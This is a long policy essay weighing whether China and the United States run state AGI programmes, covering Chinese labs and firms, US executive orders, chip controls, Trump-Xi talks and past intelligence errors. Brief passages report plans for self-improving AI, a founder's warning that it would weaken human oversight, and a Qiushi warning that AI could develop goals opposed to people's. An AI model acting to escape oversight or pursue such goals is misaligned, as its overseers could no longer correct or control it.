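One project began in May 2021, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general AI platform". Its main product is Zidong Taichu, a model that handles several kinds of data. The computing centre that hosts the model also serves local industry and reportedly had 300 companies as users by September 2024. The other project belongs to an institute that Peking University set up in Wuhan in late 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist. The institute is building a "large-scale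 social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people based on data about individuals, groups and public services. Officials could use it to test policies and watch how crowds move. The developers expect the AI to become more capable as it learns from the city, and they expect values chosen in advance to keep it in line with the Party's wishes.

The organisers say openly that they want AGI, and there is no reason to doubt them. But their work so far looks more like diffusion combined with surveillance. Wuhan's AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. An H100 delivers about one petaflop in the arithmetic commonly used for training. If Wuhan's figure uses the same arithmetic, the centre has the power of about 400 H100s, or half a per cent of Huawei's site at Horinger. Hannas and colleagues would answer that this approach needs less compute than the American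 one. That may be true, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to AGI.

They also report that the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, confirmed the state's backing for the simulator in January 2025. The passage they quote comes from a guide to AGI research and asks for realistic simulations based on physical principles. It shows that a central agency funds work under the heading of AGI, but it does not name Wuhan or mention governing a city.

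Their larger claim is that Wuhan is a trial for the whole country. A local institute promises on its website to serve the nation, but that is an ambition. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and treat single examples as representative. An article about Wuhan could easily lead readers to make both mistakes.

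### A programme without a headquarters

Johnson has the best account of how such scattered efforts could still form one programme. He argues that under the new national system, the state builds computing centres, pays for research and competitions, and sets the standards for testing models. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are then supposed to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. Analysts looking for a single laboratory like Los Alamos would miss an effort organised this way.

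Some evidence from 2026 fits the account. In February, Xi visited a technology park outside Beijing and told entrepreneurs, researchers and officials to make full use of the country's ability to concentrate resources on major projects. The city gives companies in the park free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. Both details come from a New York Times investigation that the Greek outlet Enikos summarised. But the park houses hundreds of companies, some working on brain implants or chips for missiles, and the same investigation found that China's leaders put practical applications ahead of AGI.

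Johnson's argument is weakest where it moves from companies to the state. When Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was a certainty, Johnson took this as a sign that the "Party-state" now considers it attainable. He also thinks the investment firm Shanda was moving private money to match Party priorities when it recruited a Tsinghua professor for an AGI venture. But Shanda wanted to compete with DeepSeek, whose cheap models had just surprised the world, and investors in any country might have done the same. If every company that does something the state would like counts as part of a state programme, the theory can't be proved wrong.

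A state AGI programme without a headquarters would still need someone with the authority to prioritise AGI over other uses of the same chips and people. Otherwise it is hard to distinguish from ordinary industrial policy, which also consists of subsidies, standards and encouragement. RAND attributes most of the recent growth in Chinese AI to innovation at private technology companies, and says state support made those companies more competitive.

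### The case against a programme

ChinaTalk's debate between a believer and a sceptic concludes in the sceptic's favour, especially on government policy. AI is one of many technologies the leadership promotes, and when officials discuss it they usually mean things like industrial automation. Xi praises the mobilisation that gave China nuclear weapons and a satellite, but has not applied that approach to AGI.

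A meeting with a Chinese leader shows little more than that a company is useful to the government at the time. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of the company's breakthrough in early 2025. The sceptic in the debate points out that the best seats at the meeting with Xi went to hardware companies, including Huawei and the carmaker BYD. An earlier premier had courted Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, but that did not protect Alibaba when regulators turned on technology companies.

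Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reached a similar conclusion in The Wire China later in 2025. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods are promising but probably inadequate. The top leaders have not made AGI a national priority or target, and it is unclear whether they want it. The leadership wants the economy to stop depending on cheap exports, and AI in factories and offices would help. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a Manhattan-type project, and say the real race is between American companies.

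Both articles are more convincing on whether China is racing, their main subject, than on whether it has a programme. ChinaTalk asks whether policymakers expect AI that surpasses people in essentially every field to arrive within years rather than decades. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke likewise rely on advisers who think AGI is not close. A government that expected AGI in 2045 and was patiently paying for it would not be racing by either article's standard, but it would still have a programme. The absence of a target, a budget and an office in charge, which both articles also mention, is better evidence against such a programme.

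Brookings proposes that Chinese developers are running other races, towards efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched leading American models on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. Chinese companies give their models away to win users, and they were ahead of American companies in selling phones with assistants that operate apps by themselves. The evidence for adoption and physical products is strong. Efficiency is not clearly a separate race, because a company short of chips needs efficient methods to reach AGI as much as to run a cheap chatbot. DeepSeek leads in efficiency and is also one of the two companies that Brookings lists as exceptions because they talk about AGI.

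There are more than two exceptions. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) considers why China's technology leaders talk about AGI openly and often while its policymakers hardly do. Chan suggests that officials see AI mainly as an aid to other industries, and that many people in China doubt that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, argued at a conference in January 2026 that Chinese teams quickly copy and sometimes surpass what others have shown to be possible.

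In the fuller translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Yao presents the habit of fast following partly as a weakness. He says China lacks people willing to take very risky bets, and that researchers avoid problems such as long-term memory because nobody knows whether they can be solved. Although his remark sounds like a description of strategy, it is a company scientist's complaint about the research culture and does not show that the government has chosen to come second.

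### What the companies say they want

In 2024 Liang said, "Our destination is AGI". In minutes of an investor meeting that leaked in July 2026, he called AGI DeepSeek's "main quest". ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the great majority of the company's resources go into finding the upper limits of machine intelligence, and that the company once considered closing its consumer products. Liang expects AI research to reach "self-iteration", after which AI systems would work out for themselves how to control robots. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports, citing a transcript in the state-owned outlet Yicai, that he considers computing power the biggest constraint.

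The other companies' aims are similar, with differences in emphasis:

- **Alibaba.** Wu describes AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence that can improve itself. His reasons are commercial. About half of the world's economic output goes on wages, he argues, so AGI would create the largest industry in the world.
- **Zhipu** (known abroad as Z.ai). Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, says the founders set up the company to explore what AGI is, and not simply to make money. Tang Jie, another founder, has talked of planning for AGI with an "aim to lead the world".
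- **Moonshot.** Yang Zhilin named the company after a "moonshot" to reach AGI, which he has called the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.

Not every company agrees. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that nobody knows how to reach that level of intelligence.

In 2026 several of these companies turned to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better versions of itself, which then do the same. Zhipu announced in September that about 60% of the proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising round would go into its next models and a "fully self-training system". CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes a paper published the same week by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among others. In the first stage, AI carries out improvements designed by engineers. Later it chooses its own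 upgrades and decides what it needs to learn, and in the last stage it improves the methods it uses to improve itself. The paper gives no timetable.

Tang called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would make human oversight harder (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). Tencent's Yao called self-improvement "a very plain idea" (quoted in jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). In the same post, jacquesthibs reports an impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu, at least, clearly believes in both.

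Zhipu's $3 billion commitment is the most informative of these statements, because the company could have spent the money on sales. Together the statements leave little doubt that some leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but their motives still look like those of companies. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in September that he expects AI to match him at his job within a year. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that he keeps working on it because other companies would build such systems anyway, and because he does not trust the American company Anthropic to control them. He mentioned no instructions from Beijing.

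### Who directs the companies?

There are several places to look for signs that the state sets these companies' goals or can compel them to pursue AGI.

**Ownership** gives the state little control over DeepSeek. Liang still owned about 78% after the company raised $7.4 billion in June 2026, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng becomes the world's richest AI model creator*. He contributed $3 billion of that himself, and the remaining $4.4 billion would buy outsiders less than a tenth of the company at its $50 billion valuation. The article nonetheless describes an influx of state and corporate capital that turns DeepSeek into a "critical national asset". iDNES.cz's *DeepSeek vystřelil Lianga mezi nejbohatší* names Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the investors. Zhipu has taken money from several state-led funds, and Moonshot from Alibaba and Tencent. Shareholdings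 are an imperfect measure of state control in China, since the Party can pressure a company without owning any of it.

Funding matters most as evidence of a state programme when it has conditions attached. A city that gives free computing power to hundreds of companies is encouraging an industry. A grant that Zhipu would lose if it abandoned AGI for office software would show that the state was directing the company's work, but no such grant is publicly known.

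**Compute** is more revealing, because it is scarce. According to the leaked minutes, Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek and sold more to bigger internet companies. A state that had chosen DeepSeek to build AGI would have supplied it first. Liang told investors that those competitors need Huawei's chips more than he does, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". He bought from Huawei mainly to support the domestic hardware industry. So where national policy visibly affects DeepSeek's choices, it favours self-reliance, which probably slows the work on AGI.

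If officials appointed the heads of laboratories or moved scientists between companies, that would be evidence of state direction. Public accounts instead describe hiring and management closer to Silicon Valley's. A profile translated by Zhou (2026), in *The Thirty-Something Coup*, describes technologists of around thirty who gained power inside the companies before their products had made money. Tencent hired Yao away from OpenAI. DeepSeek's employees choose their own projects for at least half of their working time and rarely work late, which would be unusual in a crash programme.

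Travel limits on leading AI engineers are fairly weak evidence of a state AGI programme. A government that imposed them would show that it valued the engineers' knowledge and feared they might leak it or emigrate, but it could have the same fears about people who make batteries or chips. The limits would be stronger evidence if they applied only to people working on one AGI project.

**Licensing** is the state's strongest lever. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Carnegie's Matt Sheehan explains that the approvals that delayed Chinese chatbots in 2023 worked as licences but have since become more like registration. Companies still have to run and submit many tests, overwhelmingly on political and social content. The safety framework of September 2026 is not legally binding, but OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* reports that the regulator refers to it when companies register. The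 article describes companies accelerating while the state brakes, and gives this as the reason China can move towards AGI in a single direction. But if the state only slows companies down, it has not chosen AGI as their goal.

Beijing's control may soon tighten. ChinaTalk notes a July 2026 Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Chan had listed a move towards closed models as one sign that Beijing was racing, reasoning that a country would protect a strategic lead. By the summer that sign was harder to interpret, because a government might also restrict a model that was good at hacking. Xi has meanwhile continued to praise open models. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, recorded after his July speech, the staff were still debating whether Beijing could catch a dangerous model before a company released it to everyone. If the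 state were directing the work, it would presumably know about such a model before its release.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is over what AGI means. CSET's 2022 study of who in China was working on general AI looked for broadly capable AI that works by itself in unfamiliar situations. It rejected the term AGI, along with the term's usual association with human-level intelligence. The Wuhan study returned to the usual human-level meaning and called AGI a national goal. ChinaTalk's test is stricter than either. There is plenty of evidence of work on broadly capable AI, but it cannot support a claim about human-level AI.

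Hannas and Chang told Kuo, a columnist at The Diplomat, that the language is no obstacle. Their team has read thousands of Chinese documents and finds that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, so that both countries are "talking the same endgame". They are right about many scientists and about founders such as Wu. The People's Daily article that sceptics cite as proof of the modest meaning also partly supports Hannas and Chang. In the passage that Chan translates, the newspaper equates general AI with "strong AI" and says general AI can "make inferences in a human-like way". The article therefore supports the sceptics less than ChinaTalk's summary suggests. Still, it does not describe a machine that matches people at most mental work, or call for one to be built.

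Analysts cannot determine from evidence which definition is correct, but they can find out which one a ministry uses by reading the tests a project must pass before it gets paid.

The two sides also disagree about whether research counts as a programme. Judged by the four conditions for a state AGI programme, the main candidates look like this:

| Candidate | Explicit AGI goal | Dedicated resources | Central authority | Priority |
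|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGAI | Yes | Its own staff and a national laboratory, of unknown budget | Central backing, but no known power over other bodies | No public sign |
| Wuhan projects | Yes | Partly, since local companies share the computing centre | No public sign | No public sign |
| DeepSeek | Yes, set by its founder | Yes, mostly private | No public sign | Within the company, but not in Huawei's allocation of chips |

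Running CSET's search on other countries' papers would show whether China's output is unusual for its size. Knowing BIGAI's budget and its share of publicly owned compute would show whether the state regards it as a flagship or as one institute among many.

A third disagreement is over which projects show what the central government wants. Chan counts BIGAI among local laboratories, but two central ministries helped to found it, so Johnson's description is better. The competitions in Anhui and Inner Mongolia are much weaker evidence of the central government's aims. The Wuhan system offers a fairly clean test, since its developers have promised a nationwide rollout. If a central ministry orders other cities to install the system and pays for it, Hannas and colleagues will have been right about its importance. Analysts would still have to check whether the ministry was paying for AGI or for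 a tool to manage cities.

Finally, the two sides use evidence from different periods. CSET's papers date from 2018 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT. ChinaTalk's verdict describes early 2025, when no large Chinese start-up, with the possible exception of DeepSeek, was worth more than $3.3 billion. By mid-2026 DeepSeek alone was worth about $50 billion, so ChinaTalk's description of investors as hesitant is out of date. Its description of the government has held up better. Thompson recalls that experts long insisted that neither China's government nor its laboratories were "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI was coming. That claim was already doubtful for the laboratories in 2024, when Liang named AGI as his goal.

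Official thinking may be changing too. In mid-November 2026 the Party journal Qiushi warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view. The article makes it hard to maintain that nobody near the leadership takes very powerful AI seriously. But Qiushi assigned no task or money, and the known plans for self-improving AI still come from companies, universities and research laboratories.

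## What does the United States' record look like by the same tests?

American companies state their ambitions at least as openly as Chinese ones do, and the largest have far more compute. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to trying to build AGI, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Like the statements of DeepSeek's founder, these examples show what companies want, and the government's aims may be different.

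Commentators in both countries often overlook this difference. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, writes that "America" is obsessed with building better AI faster because it thinks the first nation to reach true superintelligence wins everything. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, writes that the United States hopes to beat China to the "singularity", the moment when machines surpass people. Di is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing and often meets Chinese officials, so this view may have some influence. Both writers could be right about Silicon Valley, but neither identifies anyone in the American government who has decided to build such a machine.

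### What Washington has ordered, funded or only discussed

| Evidence for a programme | What it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's call for an AGI programme, 2024 | Advice | Binds nobody |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | A plan, with orders on some parts of it | Recommends more than 90 policies |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | An order | Applies AI to scientific research |
| Backing for data centres, 2025–26 | An order and speeches | Speeds up building that companies mostly pay for |
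| "Super Intelligence", September 2026 | An order about wording | Replaces "AI" in official documents |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Rhetoric and a task force | Coordinates agencies and prepares a report |

None of these is a budget for AGI, and only the oldest, the recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, has AGI as its goal. The Commission wanted Congress to fund an AGI programme and let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI and data-centre companies. It also wanted the work to have the highest priority rating the Defense Department can attach to a supplier's order. Such a programme would have come close to meeting all four conditions, but there is no public sign that Congress has acted on the recommendation in the two years since.

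The AI Action Plan's full title begins with "Winning the Race", but its contents suggest a race for markets. Di lists its three priorities as faster innovation, American infrastructure, and leadership in AI diplomacy and security. Trump signed three executive orders that July, which are better evidence than the plan because agencies have to obey them. According to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*, they covered exports of American AI, ideological bias in the government's own AI tools, and faster construction of data infrastructure. The administration wants its allies to adopt American chips, models, software and standards together, and a government that measures success by foreign adoption is aiming to lead the industry.

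In a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump used a more alarming phrase, writing that American leadership in AI will promote "dominance across many domains". But the order is about regulation, and removing barriers for companies would help an ordinary software industry as much as a race to AGI, so the phrase is weak evidence of a bid for a decisive strategic advantage.

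The Genesis Mission comes closest to a technical programme run by the state. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* describes it as a national effort to accelerate scientific discovery with AI. Trump assigned it to the Department of Energy and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But China's planners also want to lead a "paradigm shift" in AI-assisted science, and it would be inconsistent to treat their plan as science policy but the Genesis Mission as an AGI programme. An executive order also cannot appropriate money. The mission would be stronger evidence of an AGI programme if the department's budget began to pay for training general frontier models.

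Companies pay for most of the new data centres. Trump urges towns to charge the builders but not to turn them away. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 he also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforced this, the state would be directing AI's most expensive resource, but only where it is built. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had announced licence requirements for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The exemption would make little sense if those companies could not build there, so the policy does not look settled.

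### A new name for AI

The term "super intelligence" is now as hard to interpret in American texts as "general AI" is in Chinese ones. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "Artificial Intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the new term covers what the law already calls AI: any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That definition includes spam filters. In remarks quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, Trump complained that "artificial" made a powerful technology sound fake.

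An analyst in Beijing who counts the term in American documents will therefore find a sharp rise in October 2026 that reflects only a change of vocabulary. When Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", he was talking about AI in general, much as Putin was in 2017. The definition may change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one. If the new definition required abilities far beyond those of human experts, an official promise to lead in SI would mean much more.

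For now, the Super Intelligence Force is a task force on AI that coordinates federal work so that America "continues to lead the World", according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Clayton's colleagues on it include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff. That reporting line gives the task force some central authority, but Trump has not said what powers it has.

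The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the government should play, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. A government already running an AGI programme would have less need for such a report. Clayton, however, leans towards racing. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", in an interview quoted in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

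### The evidence against

The US government seems to have little control over what the laboratories build, unlike in the Manhattan Project, when DuPont produced plutonium for the government. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that "encourages" developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). That autumn six companies signed a voluntary "constitution" for policing their own technology.

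The government does have ways to pressure the companies. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes mutual dependence in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Officials need the companies' models, chips and engineers, while the companies need permits, electricity, government contracts and export licences. A determined president could use the companies' dependence to take charge of a laboratory, perhaps secretly.

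Trump's remarks on the dangers of AI vary too much to be strong evidence. In September 2026 he said the country would not be "putting on brakes" and claimed a lead over China of at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November he conceded that the technology "may be too super". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he was open to reasonable regulation unless it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In these remarks he defends the US lead and the AI industry but doesn't mention AGI.

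Trump's chip policy is more revealing, because a government racing to AGI would hesitate to sell its rival the chips needed to build it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump has suggested that China might buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. He has also said he would be content to sell none, although China would then make its own. His cabinet is divided, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in favour of sales and Bessent warier of China.

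The rules of 16 November are evidence for the opposite conclusion. They are meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in data centres in third countries, which AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* describes as a large grey market. A Chinese procurement executive told Caixin magazine that losing those data centres would leave China's AI industry in a "precarious position", according to a translation in Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026).

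The test of pooled chips needs adjusting for the United States. A shortage of chips makes pooling difficult in China, but the US government wouldn't need to pool them because it could hire one company that already owns an enormous cluster. With the same invented numbers as for China, seeing no pooling lowers a 20% estimate that Washington has a programme only to about 17%. If Washington would license H200s to China with a probability of 20% if it had a programme and 50% if it had none, the estimate then falls to about 8%. But the H200 is a second-tier chip, and a government with a programme might still be willing to allow its sale. If the probability of licensing with a programme is 35% instead of 20%, the estimate is about 13%. A contract that paid one laboratory to build AGI would change these estimates far more than another speech or task force.

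A state can race to build AGI without a programme of its own, by removing obstacles for companies that have one. On present evidence, this describes the United States better than it describes China. The US government avoids rules that would slow American laboratories and tries to slow China's, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect of a racing state. But a government that only wanted to protect a profitable industry might do the same, so this behaviour does not prove that AGI is the motive.

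### How Beijing reads American policy

Chinese scholars judge American aims largely from export controls. Cai describes three stages. In his first term, Trump restricted particular companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration targeted the inputs that limit Chinese AI, including chip design, manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory. In his second term, Trump is also competing to get the world to adopt American technology. Cai thinks Americans agree that they should compete with China but disagree about how to do it and how much to sacrifice for it.

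This account fits the American texts well without requiring an AGI programme. However, the second stage would look much the same to a Chinese observer whether Washington wanted to deny China better weapons, protect its companies' lead or get to AGI first. American officials describe the controls as a matter of national security, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest ones. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank, said the United States had introduced new "negative factors" and should take concrete steps to address them.

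American chip sales to China are evidence against an American race to AGI, but they do little to reassure China because they can also look hostile. Cai explains that American chipmakers want to keep selling to China because a ban would speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. A reader in Beijing could conclude that the sales are meant to hold Huawei back, which is one possible reason for leaving H200s in Hong Kong.

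Di goes further than Cai in treating the companies' aims as the country's. He argues that Silicon Valley's political right, represented by the investor Peter Thiel, has become a main source of the Trump administration's money and senior officials. This would explain how a belief in superintelligence might spread from companies to the government, but it would not show that the government had acted on it. Di also doubts that the singularity will ever come, and he advises China to spread cheap, open models around the world instead.

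### "Coordinated play"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI called for slower development of frontier AI. Chinese state media reacted with scorn. CNA reports that China Daily called the appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared the proposal to a club that drafts its rules before announcing its guest list. Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook" and said its true purpose was to curb China's AI and exclude China from global governance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said more mildly that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve nobody.

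These reactions are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, since state newspapers would probably have attacked the proposal even if officials privately thought it sincere. They also do not show that Beijing dismisses the danger. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. Later that month, Xi and Trump agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

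The editorials have a point about motives. Anthropic publicly supports strict controls on chip exports to China, so it was asking for a slower race while trying to deny its rivals the chips they need to compete. It could want both because it sincerely fears AI or because it simply wants to win.

Trump's response weakens China Daily's theory that the appeals were part of an American plan, because he would presumably have supported them if they were. He instead refused to slow down, and said he did not want to open up American AI to China because "when you're leading, you don't open it up".

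### What would make restraint believable?

A mutual pause does little to reduce the leader's lead. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, roughly what Trump claims, and both countries stop frontier training for six months. When they start again, it is still 12 months ahead. If the United States stops alone, its lead may shrink to six months. If the lead is really about half a year, as most of the experts VandeHei talked to think, stopping alone could erase it. A leader would propose a mutual pause whether it feared losing control of AI or only wanted to keep its lead, so the follower cannot infer the leader's motive from the proposal.

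This arithmetic overstates the leader's advantage in one respect. Huawei could keep improving its chips during a pause, so some Americans would see even a mutual pause as favouring China. But Beijing cannot easily tell whether an American official accepts that disadvantage or plans to cheat, because a laboratory can stop releasing models while it continues to train them. The three executives also had no authority to bind their government or each other.

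A believable offer would have to hurt a leader who was bluffing. There are several ways to design one:

- A ceiling on capability would cost more than a timed pause. If American laboratories stopped at their present level while Chinese ones could continue until they reached it, the United States would give up its lead.
- Washington could go first. A six-month halt at one large American site would be expensive, and China could check part of it by satellite, although idle-looking buildings would not prove that training had stopped elsewhere.
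- A limit passed by Congress would tie a president's hands more tightly than a speech or a company's promise, since breaking it would mean breaking or repealing a law.
- Anthropic has proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. For Beijing, much depends on whom they answer to. Monitors who reported only to Washington would reassure Americans and nobody else.

Each option has drawbacks for the United States, which is partly why it could work as a test. China might still suspect a hidden laboratory, and a ceiling would be dangerous for Americans if China broke it first. A country that seriously feared losing control of AI might accept some of this risk, while one that mainly wanted to stay ahead would probably refuse.

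### One meeting, two records

Trump and Xi have discussed limits on AI at three meetings in 2026. In May, after their summit in Beijing, Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The Next Web considered this more a procedural signal than a policy announcement. The September summit in Washington produced the incident channel and plans for a November dialogue on AI.

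Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Trump announced that they would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", and Bessent described an agreement on military AI. The main Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| "Guardrails" | Trump: both leaders agreed to them | Not mentioned |
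| Human control | Bessent: the leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions, and that AI must not act alone in "major military actions" | Xi: the countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control. No mention of the military |
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", a term Trump says Xi likes | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Agreed next step | No details | An action plan for "strategic stability", not specifically about AI |
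| Form | Remarks to the press. No official summary by 20 November | A state news report, published the same day |

Both accounts mention human control, but Xinhua describes it as Xi's proposal, while Bessent describes it as something both leaders accepted. This difference does not prove that either side is lying, because official Chinese summaries leave things out and Trump may have treated a friendly conversation as a deal. Global Times later reported Trump's remark in a softer form, saying the countries "could" work together on safeguards.

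The governments could agree on a text when they wanted to. That same day Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration that covered nuclear war and other subjects. Sinocism found the American and Chinese versions identical except for the translation of Xi's title. They issued no similar text on AI, which suggests that the guardrails were still mostly an idea.

Bessent's version would not restrain the development of AI even if both governments confirmed it. It concerns who launches a military operation, so a country could comply while building AGI as fast as possible. Bessent said on television that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition and that "we must stay ahead". Joe Biden and Xi made a similar promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new version has no public definition of "major", and *Trump and Xi agreed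 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Events that week support his interpretation. Trump's government tightened its chip controls three days before his meeting with Xi, and on the day itself Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Neither leader made any concessions in exchange for the word "guardrails".

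The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they publish a text there, its inspection clauses will be better evidence of their intentions than its title. A joint ban on a particular use of AI, with a way for each country to check the other's compliance, would at least show that both were willing to give something up. Analysts could learn more about AGI ambitions from limits on the compute used in a single training run, because such limits would slow an AGI programme far more than they would slow the spread of AI through hospitals and factories.

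## How have analysts misjudged rivals' programmes before?

An analyst looking for a rival's AGI programme can see one that does not exist or miss one that does. Nobody can yet verify today's judgements about China or the United States, but historians can check earlier judgements about several older programmes because archives have opened, defectors have talked and inspectors have visited the sites.

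### Programmes that were small or absent

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and two months later it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts estimated how many missiles the factories could build and assumed that Moscow would want them quickly. Their estimates led to talk of a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that became an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

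| Date of American estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 already |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 already |
| Actual number, September 1961 | About 4, plus pads at a test site |

Photographs from the Corona satellites corrected the error. The first film came back in August 1960, and a year later the satellites had covered enough of the Soviet Union to rule out a large missile force. The missile was slow to fuel and needed an enormous launch pad, so Moscow had built only a few and was waiting for a better design. American analysts had correctly identified the programme but misjudged what the leaders had decided to do with it. An analyst who counts the AI chips in China and assumes the government will pool them could make the same mistake.

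The wartime fear of a German atomic bomb was more reasonable. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Germany also still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists. The Americans assumed that a country with this start would be racing to build a bomb. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late for the war and gave up control of the project. The scientists who carried on never achieved a sustained chain reaction.

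In November 1944, Allied investigators found convincing proof that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb, in papers that one of Heisenberg's colleagues had left in Strasbourg. Jackson's *Book Review Roundtable* summarises the historian Vince Houghton's view that American intelligence on Germany was "immensely successful" because General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, controlled all of the intelligence work. American intelligence reached the right answer, but more than two years after the German army had lost interest. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he heard the news, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

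American intelligence underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991. Inspectors dismantled the programme after the war, but in October 2002 American intelligence wrongly concluded that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding it and already had chemical and biological weapons. CIA analysts thought Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, while experts at the Energy Department correctly thought the tubes were for rockets. Analysts also relied on an informant who had made up his account of mobile laboratories for germ weapons.

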